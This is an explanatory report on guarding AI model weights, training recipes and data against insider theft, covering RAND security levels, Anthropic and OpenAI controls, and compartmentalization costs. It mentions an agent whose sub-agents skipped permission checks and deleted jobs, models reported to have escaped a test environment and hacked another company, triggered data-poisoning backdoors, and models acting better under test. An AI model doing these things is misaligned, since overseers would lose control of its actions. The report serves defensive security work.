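Keeping weights on a few servers mainly protects against careless insiders. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes controls that prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. An engineer who picks the wrong destination should get an error message instead of creating an unguarded copy. But an administrator who can change those controls can still get the weights out.

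Limiting access to a short list of people keeps out other employees and any hacker who takes over their accounts, but it does not protect the weights from the people on the list. The list must also cover automated accounts, because those that load or back up weights can often read them, and whoever controls such an account has the same access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data.

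### Interfaces that return answers, not the file

Most employees can use a model the way the public does, by sending a prompt to a server that holds the weights, runs the model and returns text. At WSL3, RAND wants everyone who works with the weights to go through an interface designed to resist copying. The interface's code should be small and offer only simple functions, since every extra function is another possible way to extract the weights.

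An incident at Anthropic shows how such an interface can protect model weights. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for the company exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to its models. The key gave them access to one of these models, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), nobody accessed the weights, and Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the model by cutting off their access.

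The interface doesn't stop the engineers who maintain it from reaching the weights. It also doesn't stop distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. The new model is only an imitation, but it can still be valuable. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts that measurably improve another model at high-risk tasks such as hacking. Limiting queries per account slows distillation, but it works less well on employees, because many have good reasons to run thousands of queries a day.

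### Approval and expiry

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights. Anthropic (2026) also lists plans from October 2024 to make people state a reason and confirm with a hardware security key, and to grant them only temporary access with the fewest permissions possible.

Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights can stop a lone insider who has no good reason to reach them. The rule is weaker against two insiders working together, and against someone who gets access for a real task and copies the weights while doing it. It would help more if a second person also had to approve any copying.

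An insider could also steal the weights without asking for access, by changing the program that loads them so that it sends a copy elsewhere. Anthropic's 2024 plan therefore included mandatory review of code for its production systems, under which a colleague would have to approve the change.

Time limits on access protect against people who have left or changed teams, and against thieves using stolen logins. Anthropic makes administrators of its cloud systems sign in again every hour. But on a fast connection, an hour is more than enough to copy a leading model.

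### How long does it take to copy a model?

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time needed to copy it:

- at 10 gigabits per second: 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes
- at 1 megabit per second: 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

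| Speed limit | Full file | File compressed to half its size | One-page recipe (3,000 characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 0.0000024 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 0.00024 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 0.024 seconds |

A limit on outgoing data works even if the company can't recognize what is leaving. Linwei Ding could disguise Google's documents by pasting them into notes, but renaming or encrypting a weights file barely changes its size. The limit slows the transfer, which gives the company time to notice it and perhaps to replace the model with a better one before the thief has all of it. It offers almost no protection for a training recipe, because a recipe is small.

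The limit has to apply to the total data leaving the company. If it applies to each machine separately, an insider who can send a different piece of the file from each of 100 machines at 1 megabit per second needs 22 hours instead of 93 days. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from copying the file to a portable drive, so such drives need to be banned near the servers.

The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about these bandwidth limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. They may have disagreed partly because a research system and a public service have different needs. If a model writes 75 words a second, at about six characters a word, each conversation sends 3,600 bits per second. A limit of 1 megabit per second therefore allows about 280 simultaneous conversations, which might be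 enough for a research group. A service with a million simultaneous conversations needs 3.6 gigabits per second, which is enough to send the whole weight file in 37 minutes, so it also has to check that what it sends out is ordinary text.

### Encrypting weights while a model runs

Companies can easily encrypt a stored file, but a processor normally has to decrypt weights before it can calculate with them. At that moment, an administrator who can read the machine's memory can read the weights too. Confidential computing aims to close this gap with hardware:

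1. The company stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate system.
2. The processor sets aside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read.
3. It sends the key system a signed statement of exactly which software is running in that area.
4. The key system releases the key only if the software is on an approved list.
5. The processor decrypts the weights inside the protected area and lets out only the model's answers.

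This measure is the best suited to stopping privileged users, including cloud provider staff who run the machines but don't need access to the model. It doesn't stop whoever controls the approved list, who could approve a program that prints out the weights, so changes to the list need a second approver as well. A flaw in approved software could also leak the weights, and someone with physical access might work out secrets from a chip's power use or timing.

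RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights. In mid-2024, RAND said the technology was feasible in the near term but not ready for production use.

### RAND's levels 2 to 5

RAND combines these measures in its benchmarks, and each level includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Controls on the weights | Controls on people |
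|---|---|---|
| WSL2 | Stored only on servers; copies monitored; keys in a managed system | Sensitive actions logged; hardware security keys |
| WSL3 | Central storage on dedicated machines; interfaces that resist copying | Approval by several people; insider threat program; outside experts test insider attacks |
| WSL4 | Isolated storage; output limits built into hardware; confidential computing | No devices near the servers; occasional integrity tests of employees; logs protected by hardware |
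| WSL5 | Completely isolated network, except for production use | Supervised access for everyone; rigorous device inspections; protection equal to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

The move from WSL3 to WSL4 matters most for administrators. They can often change a limit set in software, but to get past one built into hardware, they would have to tamper with equipment in a guarded room. RAND also asks for more independent layers of security at each level, with two at WSL3, four at WSL4 and eight at WSL5, so an insider who knows how to get past one layer should still face others.

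At WSL5, even people with approved access should be unable to take large amounts of data out of the room. The exception for production use is a serious weakness, because a model that serves the public has to connect to the outside world. RAND recommended developing a machine-learning version of the hardware security module, a sealed device that uses a secret key without revealing it. This version would run the model but have no function for exporting the weights.

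The experts largely agreed on WSL2 but much less on the higher levels. Some believed that RAND's list for WSL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They disagreed most about measures likely to greatly reduce productivity and collaboration.

### Researchers who need the weights themselves

An interface that returns only text is enough for people who test or use a model, but it works badly for researchers who study the model's internals and for engineers who compress it or adapt it to new chips. Their work depends on the weights that the interface is meant to hide.

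A richer interface could let researchers send inputs to one part of the model and read what comes out. But this may give away the weights. Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights, each of which multiplies a list of input numbers:

- output = W × input

If a researcher sets the first input number to 1 and all the others to 0, the output is exactly the first column of the weight table W. Moving the 1 to the second position gives the second column. With 10,000 queries, a researcher could read all 100 million weights in a table with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, and each query would look much like a normal experiment.

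The company can still rely on the limit on outgoing data, because all those columns together are as large as the file itself. Researchers could run their experiments inside the secure environment and take out only graphs and short summaries. They could also do much of their early work on smaller models that matter less if stolen. Neither arrangement helps researchers who need to search large amounts of internal data with their own tools.

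Researchers can modify a model without receiving its weights. They submit new training examples and settings to a server, which trains the model and keeps the new weights in the central store. This protects the weights from copying, but a malicious researcher could still submit examples that teach the model harmful behaviour. Researchers who write new training methods are harder to restrict because their code has to run alongside the weights. Someone else can review that code, but research code changes constantly, and a reviewer may not understand an unfamiliar method well enough to notice that the code secretly copies the weights.

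In February 2026 Anthropic considered testing a system in which all work with its models, including research and training, would go through interfaces instead of raw weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists this among several candidate projects, along with a study of using confidential computing throughout a model's development. By April the company had started two other projects, but neither of these.

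### Which insiders does Anthropic guard against?

Anthropic protects its most capable models under a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is different from RAND's level 3. The company first applied the standard when it released Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

That month it also narrowed the range of insiders the standard was meant to stop. Its policy defined basic insiders as people with no access, even temporary, to systems that process weights. Sophisticated insiders have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. The labels are misleading because they describe a person's access, not their skill. A trained spy in the sales department, for example, counts as basic unless a state has compromised them.

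Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders, but its standard excluded sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, so Anthropic no longer promised protection against the employees best placed to take the weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) preserves the reasoning behind the change. At this level, the company was mainly concerned that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model to help make weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, prompting that defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It judged that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights.

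The argument is reasonable for an employee who steals a model for a rival company, which would have its own reasons to keep the file private. It is weaker for an employee who publishes the weights, because one person can give everyone a copy that the developer can't withdraw, as the LLaMA leak showed. The small number of potential thieves is therefore only partly reassuring.

### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

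*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that the company was falling short even of the narrower promise, which still included being highly protected against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models in their own data centres. The critic argued that if an executive at one of these companies backed a theft, its staff could get physical access to machines holding the weights. The critic thought such an attempt unlikely, but believed the policy had promised to withstand it.

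In the discussion that followed, a defender of Anthropic's policy replied that people with authorized access at a partner company were also insiders, so the standard did not cover them. The critic objected that this would count far more people as insiders than readers expected. The critic estimated 2,000 to 3,000 instead of 50 to 100. The defender doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access. The critic answered that authorization mattered less than physical or digital access to the machines.

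The dispute was about whom the promise covered, and its wording was too loose to settle the question. Ordinary security usage gives Anthropic some support, since CISA's definition of an insider includes vendors. The critic can point to the policy, which listed "internal employees" among the groups it covered. Neither side presented evidence of a theft or a failed control.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the detailed lists of required controls. Its risk report that month said more plainly that ASL-3 protected against "unsophisticated insiders" but not against sophisticated ones. It defined sophisticated insiders as before, without mentioning the staff of cloud partners.

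In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry meet a much higher standard once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Even malicious employees with the highest level of access should then not be significantly better able to cause a catastrophe. Developers would probably need to restrict everyone, including the chief executive, and protect weights roughly to WSL4. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone.

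### What Anthropic is doing now

Anthropic's published controls cover much of RAND's list for WSL3, including two-person approval, limits on how fast data can leave, approved devices and software, and automatic detection of unusual activity. In the August 2026 version of the list, Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six, as ai.rud.is noted. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is sensible, but it makes the controls hard for outsiders to judge.

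In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide security effort because it believed its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. By October it had also built prototypes of isolated environments for some of its work, mostly to find out how much they would reduce productivity. It had not focused on the physical security to match, according to its safety roadmap. In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but it now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

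Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This could expose an insider who secretly swaps or alters a finished model. It wouldn't reveal harmful changes made during training, because those changes would already be part of the official weights.

Monitoring still has gaps. In an incident that Anthropic described in August 2026, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because of the deletions. It believed this was a mistake but had no record that could confirm it. An agent that had quietly copied something would have been harder to notice. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents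 from skipping the checks, and it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI described similar controls in June 2024. Several people had to approve access to storage containing sensitive research weights, and its research systems could send data only to approved internet addresses. Its 2025 safety framework called for access based on each person's job but did not tie its requirements to RAND's levels. OpenAI also limits access project by project, though this protects research knowledge more than weights.

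Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale to recommend protection around level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations were for the industry and did not describe Google's own security. RAND's threat model for level 2 leaves out insiders, so a company could follow the recommendation for a model useful in biological or cyber attacks and still have no robust defence against an employee who wanted to leak it.

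### What level have developers reached?

RAND judged in 2024 that WSL5 was not yet possible. The 2026 newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the companies with the most capable models at roughly level 3.

That estimate is probably too generous for insiders. A WSL3 system should stop insiders, but Anthropic's standard does not cover employees who can reach systems that process weights, even though the company has many of the controls on RAND's list. In August 2026, Anthropic said that no leading AI developer, itself included, could meet the security standard needed to stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable state hackers. This is stronger evidence about Anthropic than about the rest of the industry, because Anthropic knows its own defences far better than its competitors'.

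The level of security a company needs may also rise. Anthropic expects stealing weights to become more attractive as it makes it harder to get a model without safeguards in other ways, such as distillation or signing up under a false identity. It is also adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, so more machines will hold the weights and more people will be able to reach them.

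## How can training data and research knowledge be divided among staff?

A limit on outgoing data can delay the theft of a weights file by months, but a one-page training recipe would pass through it in a fraction of a second. An employee could also memorize the recipe. To protect its research, a company has to limit how much each person learns about it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out a detailed plan for doing this in July 2026.

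### How RAND's experts ranked the threats

Twenty experts took part in the study, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. They answered yes or no to whether each of five classes of attacker could carry out each kind of attack, and whether each draft security level would prevent it. RAND's researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale and compared the scores for the two questions. If most experts thought a criminal gang could bribe an employee, for example, and few thought the draft of ISL3 would prevent it, the draft was too weak.

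The researchers ended up with 44 ways to steal an insight. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six:

- drawing secrets out of an employee in casual conversation
- learning them from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding a camera or microphone inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

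All but the last can work without breaking into a company computer. The experts worried most about human sources, which include bribed employees, planted employees, and people who say too much at a conference or over dinner. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details are secret. The experts thought even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees.

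There is some evidence that people can collect sensitive information just by looking. In 2016 experiments at 46 companies in eight countries, testers who tried this succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, about half the time within 15 minutes. AI developers may be more careful than those companies were.

The ranking could partly reflect who took part, since three of the experts specialized in human intelligence and only one in AI research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not publish the individual ratings, so readers can't tell how far ahead human sources ranked. The shortage of AI researchers probably matters more for the proposed defences than for the ranking, because researchers know best which parts of their work they could do separately.

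### From informal habits to separate buildings

RAND's first level has no compartments. At the second level, ISL2, managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and anyone who wants wider access has to explain why. This requires few resources, but it depends on managers being willing to refuse colleagues.

At ISL3, the company documents its compartments, giving each one a codeword, a list of members and its own nondisclosure agreement. The company's login system enforces the list, so removing a name shuts that person out of every connected system. Labels on files prevent people from saving them to unapproved folders or cloud accounts. Monitoring software looks for suspicious patterns, such as someone repeatedly copying material from several compartments into one place.

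ISL4 gives each compartment its own encryption keys, so a thief who steals one set can open only one compartment. The operating system also tracks copies and excerpts of sensitive files and blocks attempts to save them in unapproved places. Even an administrator in one compartment should be unable to read files in another, which would have seriously hindered someone with Edward Snowden's access. The company can give each team a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the team that received it. People in powerful roles have to take holidays, because a stand-in might notice something wrong.

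At ISL5, the most sensitive compartments have isolated buildings, separate suppliers and staff who work in only one compartment. Nobody works on the protected insights from home, and some employees might have to live on site.

A secret key can itself be divided. From ISL3, RAND recommends threshold cryptography for the most important keys, which means that a minimum number of people must combine their shares to use one. In a simple version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis:

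- line: y = 7 + 3x, so the key is 7
- shares: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16)

Any two people can draw the line through their points and find the key where it crosses the vertical axis. One person can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Practical systems use a kind of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key.

RAND leaves each company to decide where its compartments begin and end. A company might separate model design from data processing, or methods that improve AI in general from those that apply to dangerous capabilities. Basing compartments on existing teams would probably disrupt work the least, but it would do little good if one team held most of what a thief wanted.

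### One fact about a training recipe

RAND illustrates the levels with an invented company in which one team has a recipe for training models with much less computation than competitors need. Dr Chen, on another team, is deciding which data to collect next, so she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix.

| Level | How she asks | What she receives | What a thief using her account could reach |
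|---|---|---|---|
| No security program | She messages a colleague | The whole recipe, in a channel dozens of people can read | The recipe |
| ISL1 | She messages a colleague on a managed, logged system | The whole recipe, from a store open to all staff | The recipe, as with any employee's account |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader | A summary of how efficiency varies with the data | Her team's files and the summary |
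| ISL3 | The owner of the recipe's compartment must agree | A summary with no techniques or settings, sent through a monitored channel | The same, but requests to several compartments raise an alarm |
| ISL4 | Two people from the recipe's compartment must agree | The summary, in a copy marked as hers | The same, but a leaked copy can lead back to her |
| ISL5 | Administrators pass on her request; she doesn't know who works on the recipe | The summary, on a portable drive, after a security officer has checked it | Her own compartment, and only from inside its building |

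Dr Chen never needs the recipe. She receives much the same information at ISL2 and every level above it, so the largest reduction in what she could leak comes at ISL2, from a conversation between two managers. The higher levels make it harder for a careless colleague to send her too much or for a thief to get around the rules.

The summary still reveals something about the recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that at ISL4, an attacker who controlled every server in her compartment would learn nothing about the recipe's compartment, but the summary would be on one of those servers. A rival would benefit from reading, for example, that training became much less efficient when computer code made up less than a quarter of the data. A patient insider could ask one sensible question a month and look like a diligent colleague. The team with the recipe would have to record its answers and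 consider what each new one reveals in combination with the others.

Her question also has a short answer. To find out whether a new dataset worked well with the recipe, she could have the other team train a small model on it and tell her the score. But if her job were to improve the recipe, no summary would be enough, and she would have to join the compartment.

### OpenAI's information tents

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was using "information tenting". Only staff whom OpenAI had read in to a project could see its code and data, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarizes the newspaper's interviews with unnamed people close to the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* gives the example of o1, a model codenamed Strawberry, which employees could discuss only with others who had access.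 McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* notes that the policy also limited conversations in shared spaces.

OpenAI had been tightening security since 2024 but moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which tents can't prevent because it uses answers OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security, not a response to any particular incident.

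In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. If each project had kept its discussions in a separate channel, the hacker might have learned about only one project.

OpenAI's tents seem to have been large at first. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper. Anyone inside a tent like that can take the whole project. Over time, OpenAI began to give more people access to just the parts they needed, though staff complained about slower work. The reported arrangement resembles RAND's ISL3, with named projects and restricted lists. OpenAI also disconnected parts of its infrastructure from outside networks, which RAND introduces for insights at ISL4. The press accounts don't mention separate encryption keys for each project.

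Someone also has to investigate the alarms that such a system produces. In 2025 OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, which worked to keep model weights and other secrets inside the company. The Information reported the dismissals and OpenAI confirmed them, according to Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. OpenAI said it was adapting to a wider range of threats as it grew, which could describe either a reorganization or a cut. Zafar does not report how many people left or whether OpenAI replaced them. In 2026 OpenAI's staff found the hidden recorder within about two days, but someone had still managed to plant it, so the incident doesn't show whether the team had become weaker.

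### Keeping a discovery secret

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They have not named the affected algorithms.

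Some US intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, according to an Axios article that interstice (2026) reposted as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. A short access list reduces that risk, but it has to include people outside the companies, because the companies reported the weaknesses to the US government.

Even if nobody leaks a secret of this kind, others may discover it. If two companies found weaknesses independently, a third could too. The public statement also gives others a reason to look, because it reveals that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and that AI research can uncover them. But the companies had to reveal something to persuade people to switch to safer encryption.

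The unreleased models need protection as well. If a model helped to find a weakness, someone with free use of it and enough computing power might find the same weakness again without opening a restricted file. If many more employees could ask the model cryptographic questions, the access list for the findings would therefore not include everyone who could learn them.

### Which training data can be divided?

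RAND's insight levels don't cover raw datasets, but a company can limit what its staff see of this data in three main ways. It can mask details such as names, split the data into separate stores, or process it in place, with staff sending a program to the data and getting back only the results.

| Data | Masking | Splitting | Processing in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| User records | Hides names, but not what users write about themselves | By region or product | Good for counts and filtering |
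| Licensed material | Little use; the model must learn from the real text | By licensor | Good for cleaning and training |
| Human ratings and tasks | Hides raters and clients | By project; ratings apart from texts | Good for training |
| Mixing recipe | Replaces dataset names with codes | Names apart from proportions | The system combines them when training starts |
| Vendors' work | Hides the client's name | By client | Vendor's staff work on the client's systems |

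**User records** are the most sensitive data for the people they describe. In January 2025 a cloud-security firm found that DeepSeek had left users' chat histories exposed (Nolan, 2025, *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users' chat histories*). Replacing account names with random codes would not protect someone who had typed their employer, town and illness into a chat.

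Analysts often need only totals, but totals can also expose individuals. Suppose an analyst asks how many users in a group mentioned bankruptcy and gets 41. If the analyst then asks about everyone in the group except one person and gets 40, that person must have mentioned bankruptcy.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. It sets a limit, ε (epsilon), on how much one person's records can affect the result:

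- chance of any given result with the person's records ≤ e^ε × chance of that result without them

The same limit applies the other way round. If ε is 0.1, including the person can make a result at most about 11 percent more likely. These limits add up, so after 20 such answers the total is 2, and including the person could make a particular set of answers up to 7.4 times as likely. The company therefore has to cap the total across all analysts, because two of them could combine their answers. Noise makes small counts unreliable, so this method works better for studying general trends than for investigating one user's complaint.

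**Licensed material** needs protection because a leak could break the company's contract with the publisher. Masking would spoil the text the company paid for. Converting the text into tokens, the numbers used in training, doesn't protect it either, because anyone with the conversion table can turn them back into words. Most engineers don't need to read the books or articles, so the company can give access only to the automated account that runs the training and show engineers just error messages and statistics. Keeping each licensor's material in a separate store makes it easier to delete when a licence ends.

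Human ratings lose most of their value when separated from the texts being rated. A thief can do little with a record that someone preferred the second answer to item 48,213. The company can store the ratings and texts separately, since only the training program needs to combine them. The instructions for raters are harder to divide. If 500 raters share 100,000 tasks equally, each sees only 0.2 percent of the tasks, but all of them need to know what counts as a good answer. For tasks that software marks, the company can store the marking program separately, since a copied task is less useful without it.

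**The mixing recipe** lists datasets and their proportions. It could identify each dataset by a code, so that one team sees that source 17 makes up 12 percent of the mix without knowing what it is, while the team that prepares the source knows its contents but not its share. An experienced insider could still rule out most of the ways to match codes to names from the sizes alone, because few datasets are as large as a crawl of the whole web.

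Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend at ISL3 that software assemble sensitive components only when a particular job runs and restrict access to the result afterwards. No document would then have to hold a complete mixing recipe. Whoever controls the software could still see everything, so the company would have replaced several human integrators with a few privileged users.

Outside vendors may work for several AI developers at once. A Chinese wall between competing clients' projects would suit these vendors well, although their managers and administrators might still see every project.

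The developer could instead have the vendor's staff work on the developer's systems, so that the vendor keeps no copies. But this gives more outsiders accounts on those systems, and contractors have already used a flaw in a data collection platform to reach one of Anthropic's models. RAND also counts companies that provide chat, document and code-hosting tools as vendors, because researchers put insights into all of these tools. One software supplier may therefore still receive everything, even if the developer divides its staff carefully.

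### Tampering with the data

An insider with permission to add or edit training data could corrupt it. A rater could give false ratings, an engineer could change the filter that removes bad examples, and someone in charge of the recipe could raise the share of a poor dataset. Splitting the work limits the damage one person can do. For example, a rater who handles 0.2 percent of the tasks can directly alter only that share.

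A small change to the training data may be enough to compromise a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which researchers added specially written files to the training data of code-completion models. The models then suggested insecure code in certain situations, but their overall accuracy did not fall, so a company that checked only overall performance would have missed the change.

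Rules designed to prevent leaks do little to stop insiders from tampering with training data. The Bell-LaPadula access rules, for example, let people add to files they have no right to read. Training data is often produced in a similar way, by contractors who will never see the finished recipe or the weights but who write examples that help shape a company's most protected model.

Random checks help only if the sample is large. Suppose an insider has doctored 250 examples in a dataset of a million, and a reviewer reads 1,000 at random:

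- chance of seeing at least one doctored example = 1 − (1 − 0.00025)^1,000 ≈ 22%

The reviewer would need to read about 12,000 examples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a doctored one, and would also have to recognize it on sight. Compartments can make recognition less likely, because a colleague on another team who would have noticed something odd no longer sees the data.

A company can require a second person to approve changes to datasets, filters and proportions. It can also record a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents, for each approved dataset and check it again just before training. Any later edit would change the fingerprint, but a dataset poisoned before approval would still match. Asking two people to rate the same item independently can expose one dishonest rater, though not a dishonest author of the instructions they both follow.

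An insider could also tamper with training data in order to steal. Security staff at leading AI companies worry that someone could poison the data so that a model behaves normally until it meets a certain phrase or date, and then copies secrets to a less protected place. The insider would need to be able to change the data, but would not need to be able to read the secrets. RAND calls this a very sophisticated attack. In an Anthropic experiment, planted behaviour survived safety training, which supports part of the idea, but the experiment did not involve theft.

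### AI assistants that read across compartments

An AI assistant that searches a company's code and documents with its own broad permissions can reveal a restricted project to any employee who asks, even if nobody intends harm.

The company can fix this by having the assistant search with the permissions of whoever is asking. It also has to control what the assistant stores. A summary written for someone in the recipe's compartment needs that compartment's label, or the assistant might reuse it when Dr Chen asks a similar question.

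Access is harder to restrict once an assistant has been trained on the documents, because the information becomes part of the weights, where the company can't attach an access list to each fact. The company could train a separate assistant for every combination of compartments that a person might belong to, but five compartments have 31 possible combinations. A simpler solution is to train one assistant without the sensitive material and let it look up restricted documents when an authorized person asks.

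At ISL2, RAND wants companies to review any use of sensitive insights as training data and keep the resulting model within the same security boundary. At ISL4, people who work with sensitive insights can't use coding assistants that send material to an outside vendor. Outsiders may also be able to exploit an assistant's access. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat that let attackers extract code and secret keys from private projects.

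Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can move information between compartments as well as reveal it. An agent might read a file in one compartment, write a plan based on it, and pass the plan to an agent in another. Labels that follow the information could stop the transfer, but an agent that works across many projects would soon accumulate so many labels that almost nobody would be allowed to read its output. Starting a new agent with no memory for each task avoids this, but loses whatever the last one had learned.

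Agents also let people do more with the same permissions. Companies could grant broad access partly because nobody had time to read everything they were allowed to open. An agent can read all of it overnight, while Robert Hanssen took years to exploit his access to the FBI's files. Permissions that seemed tolerable for a person may therefore be far too broad for an agent acting on that person's behalf.

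### Could a model itself be an insider?

The usual definition of an insider covers only people, so it leaves out misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend. But an agent inside an AI company may have authorized access to code, data and computing power, and it could misuse them because of a flaw in its training or because someone tampered with it. People who favor treating models as insiders therefore argue that the company should restrict and monitor them as it would an employee whose loyalty it can't verify.

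*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an internal testing environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, called on OpenAI to publish far more about the incident. It is strong evidence that a model can get past limits on its access, but it doesn't establish that a model would try to leak its developer's secrets.

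RAND's researchers had a category for theft by misaligned AI when they analysed the workshop discussions, but their final list of 44 attacks has no separate entry for it. In that list, AI systems are mostly things that people exploit or that leak by accident.

Some methods work better on models than on employees. A company can record everything an agent does, test it in thousands of staged situations and withdraw its access immediately, without breaking any employment law. But the threat of prison, which governments rely on to keep former officials quiet, would not obviously deter a model. A model that recognizes a test might also behave better during the test than in actual use.

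The most serious difference is that many agents may be copies of one model. Suppose five compartments each have their own agent, and each agent has a 1 percent chance of leaking. If the agents were independent, the chance that all five leaked would be one in ten billion. If they run on the same weights and a flaw in those weights causes the leaks, the chance could be close to 1 percent. Separate permissions still limit what each copy can reach, but they can't make the copies' failures independent. Using different models in different compartments might help, provided the models weren't trained on the same flawed data.

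## How much research does compartmentalization cost?

Rules that slow down a thief also slow down honest colleagues. In RAND's fictional company, more people have to approve or check Dr Chen's summary of the training recipe as the security level rises, and she learns only what she thought to ask about.

### How walls slow research

Teams that can't see each other's work may duplicate it. They are especially likely to repeat failures, because a team that abandons an idea rarely tells other teams. If five compartments each spend a week of computing time on the same bad idea, the company pays for five weeks instead of one. Some repetition is useful, since two teams that reach the same result independently have checked each other's work, but a company would get more from choosing which results to check.

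Mistakes can also last longer. People inside a compartment may not know enough about the rest of the project to notice them, and the person who would notice at once may work in a different compartment.

New methods often combine ideas that different people already had. If a company divides 1,000 researchers into five compartments of 200, only a fifth of the possible pairs of colleagues can still compare notes freely:

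- open company: 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs
- five compartments: 5 × (200 × 199 ÷ 2) = 99,500 pairs

The real loss is smaller if compartments follow existing teams, since most of the separated pairs would have had little to tell each other anyway. But managers can't know in advance which pairs would have had something useful to share.

How much time a researcher loses waiting for permission depends on whether she can do other work in the meantime. A researcher who needs something from another compartment twice a month, and waits three working days each time, loses more than a quarter of her time if she can do nothing else. If she can switch to another task and loses only two hours per request, the total is about 2 percent.

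Some researchers won't accept strict rules. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include strict policies on international travel, a duty to report relationships, and company review of what employees publish. A researcher with several job offers can choose an employer without these rules, and the company that has them will never find out what that researcher would have contributed.

### Groves's rule and Oppenheimer's colloquium

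The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best-known test of compartmentalization in research. It employed more than 100,000 people at sites across the United States. Its head, General Leslie Groves, wanted each of them to know only what their job required. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum.

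In his 1962 memoir, Groves argued that the rule made the project both more secure and more efficient, because it kept people focused on their own tasks. This is plausible for the huge plants that produced uranium and plutonium, where most of the work was routine. Many scientists disagreed. Leo Szilard, a physicist in the Chicago part of the project, argued after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb. Both claims are hard to test because there was no second project for comparison.

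The bomb's designers were at first scattered across several universities. David Hawkins, the official historian of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote that even the first calculations were "seriously hampered" because the people doing them did not belong to one organization in one place (reprinted in Los Alamos Science, 1983). In 1943 the government responded by bringing the designers together in a single fenced laboratory in New Mexico, where they could talk to each other much more freely than Groves allowed elsewhere.

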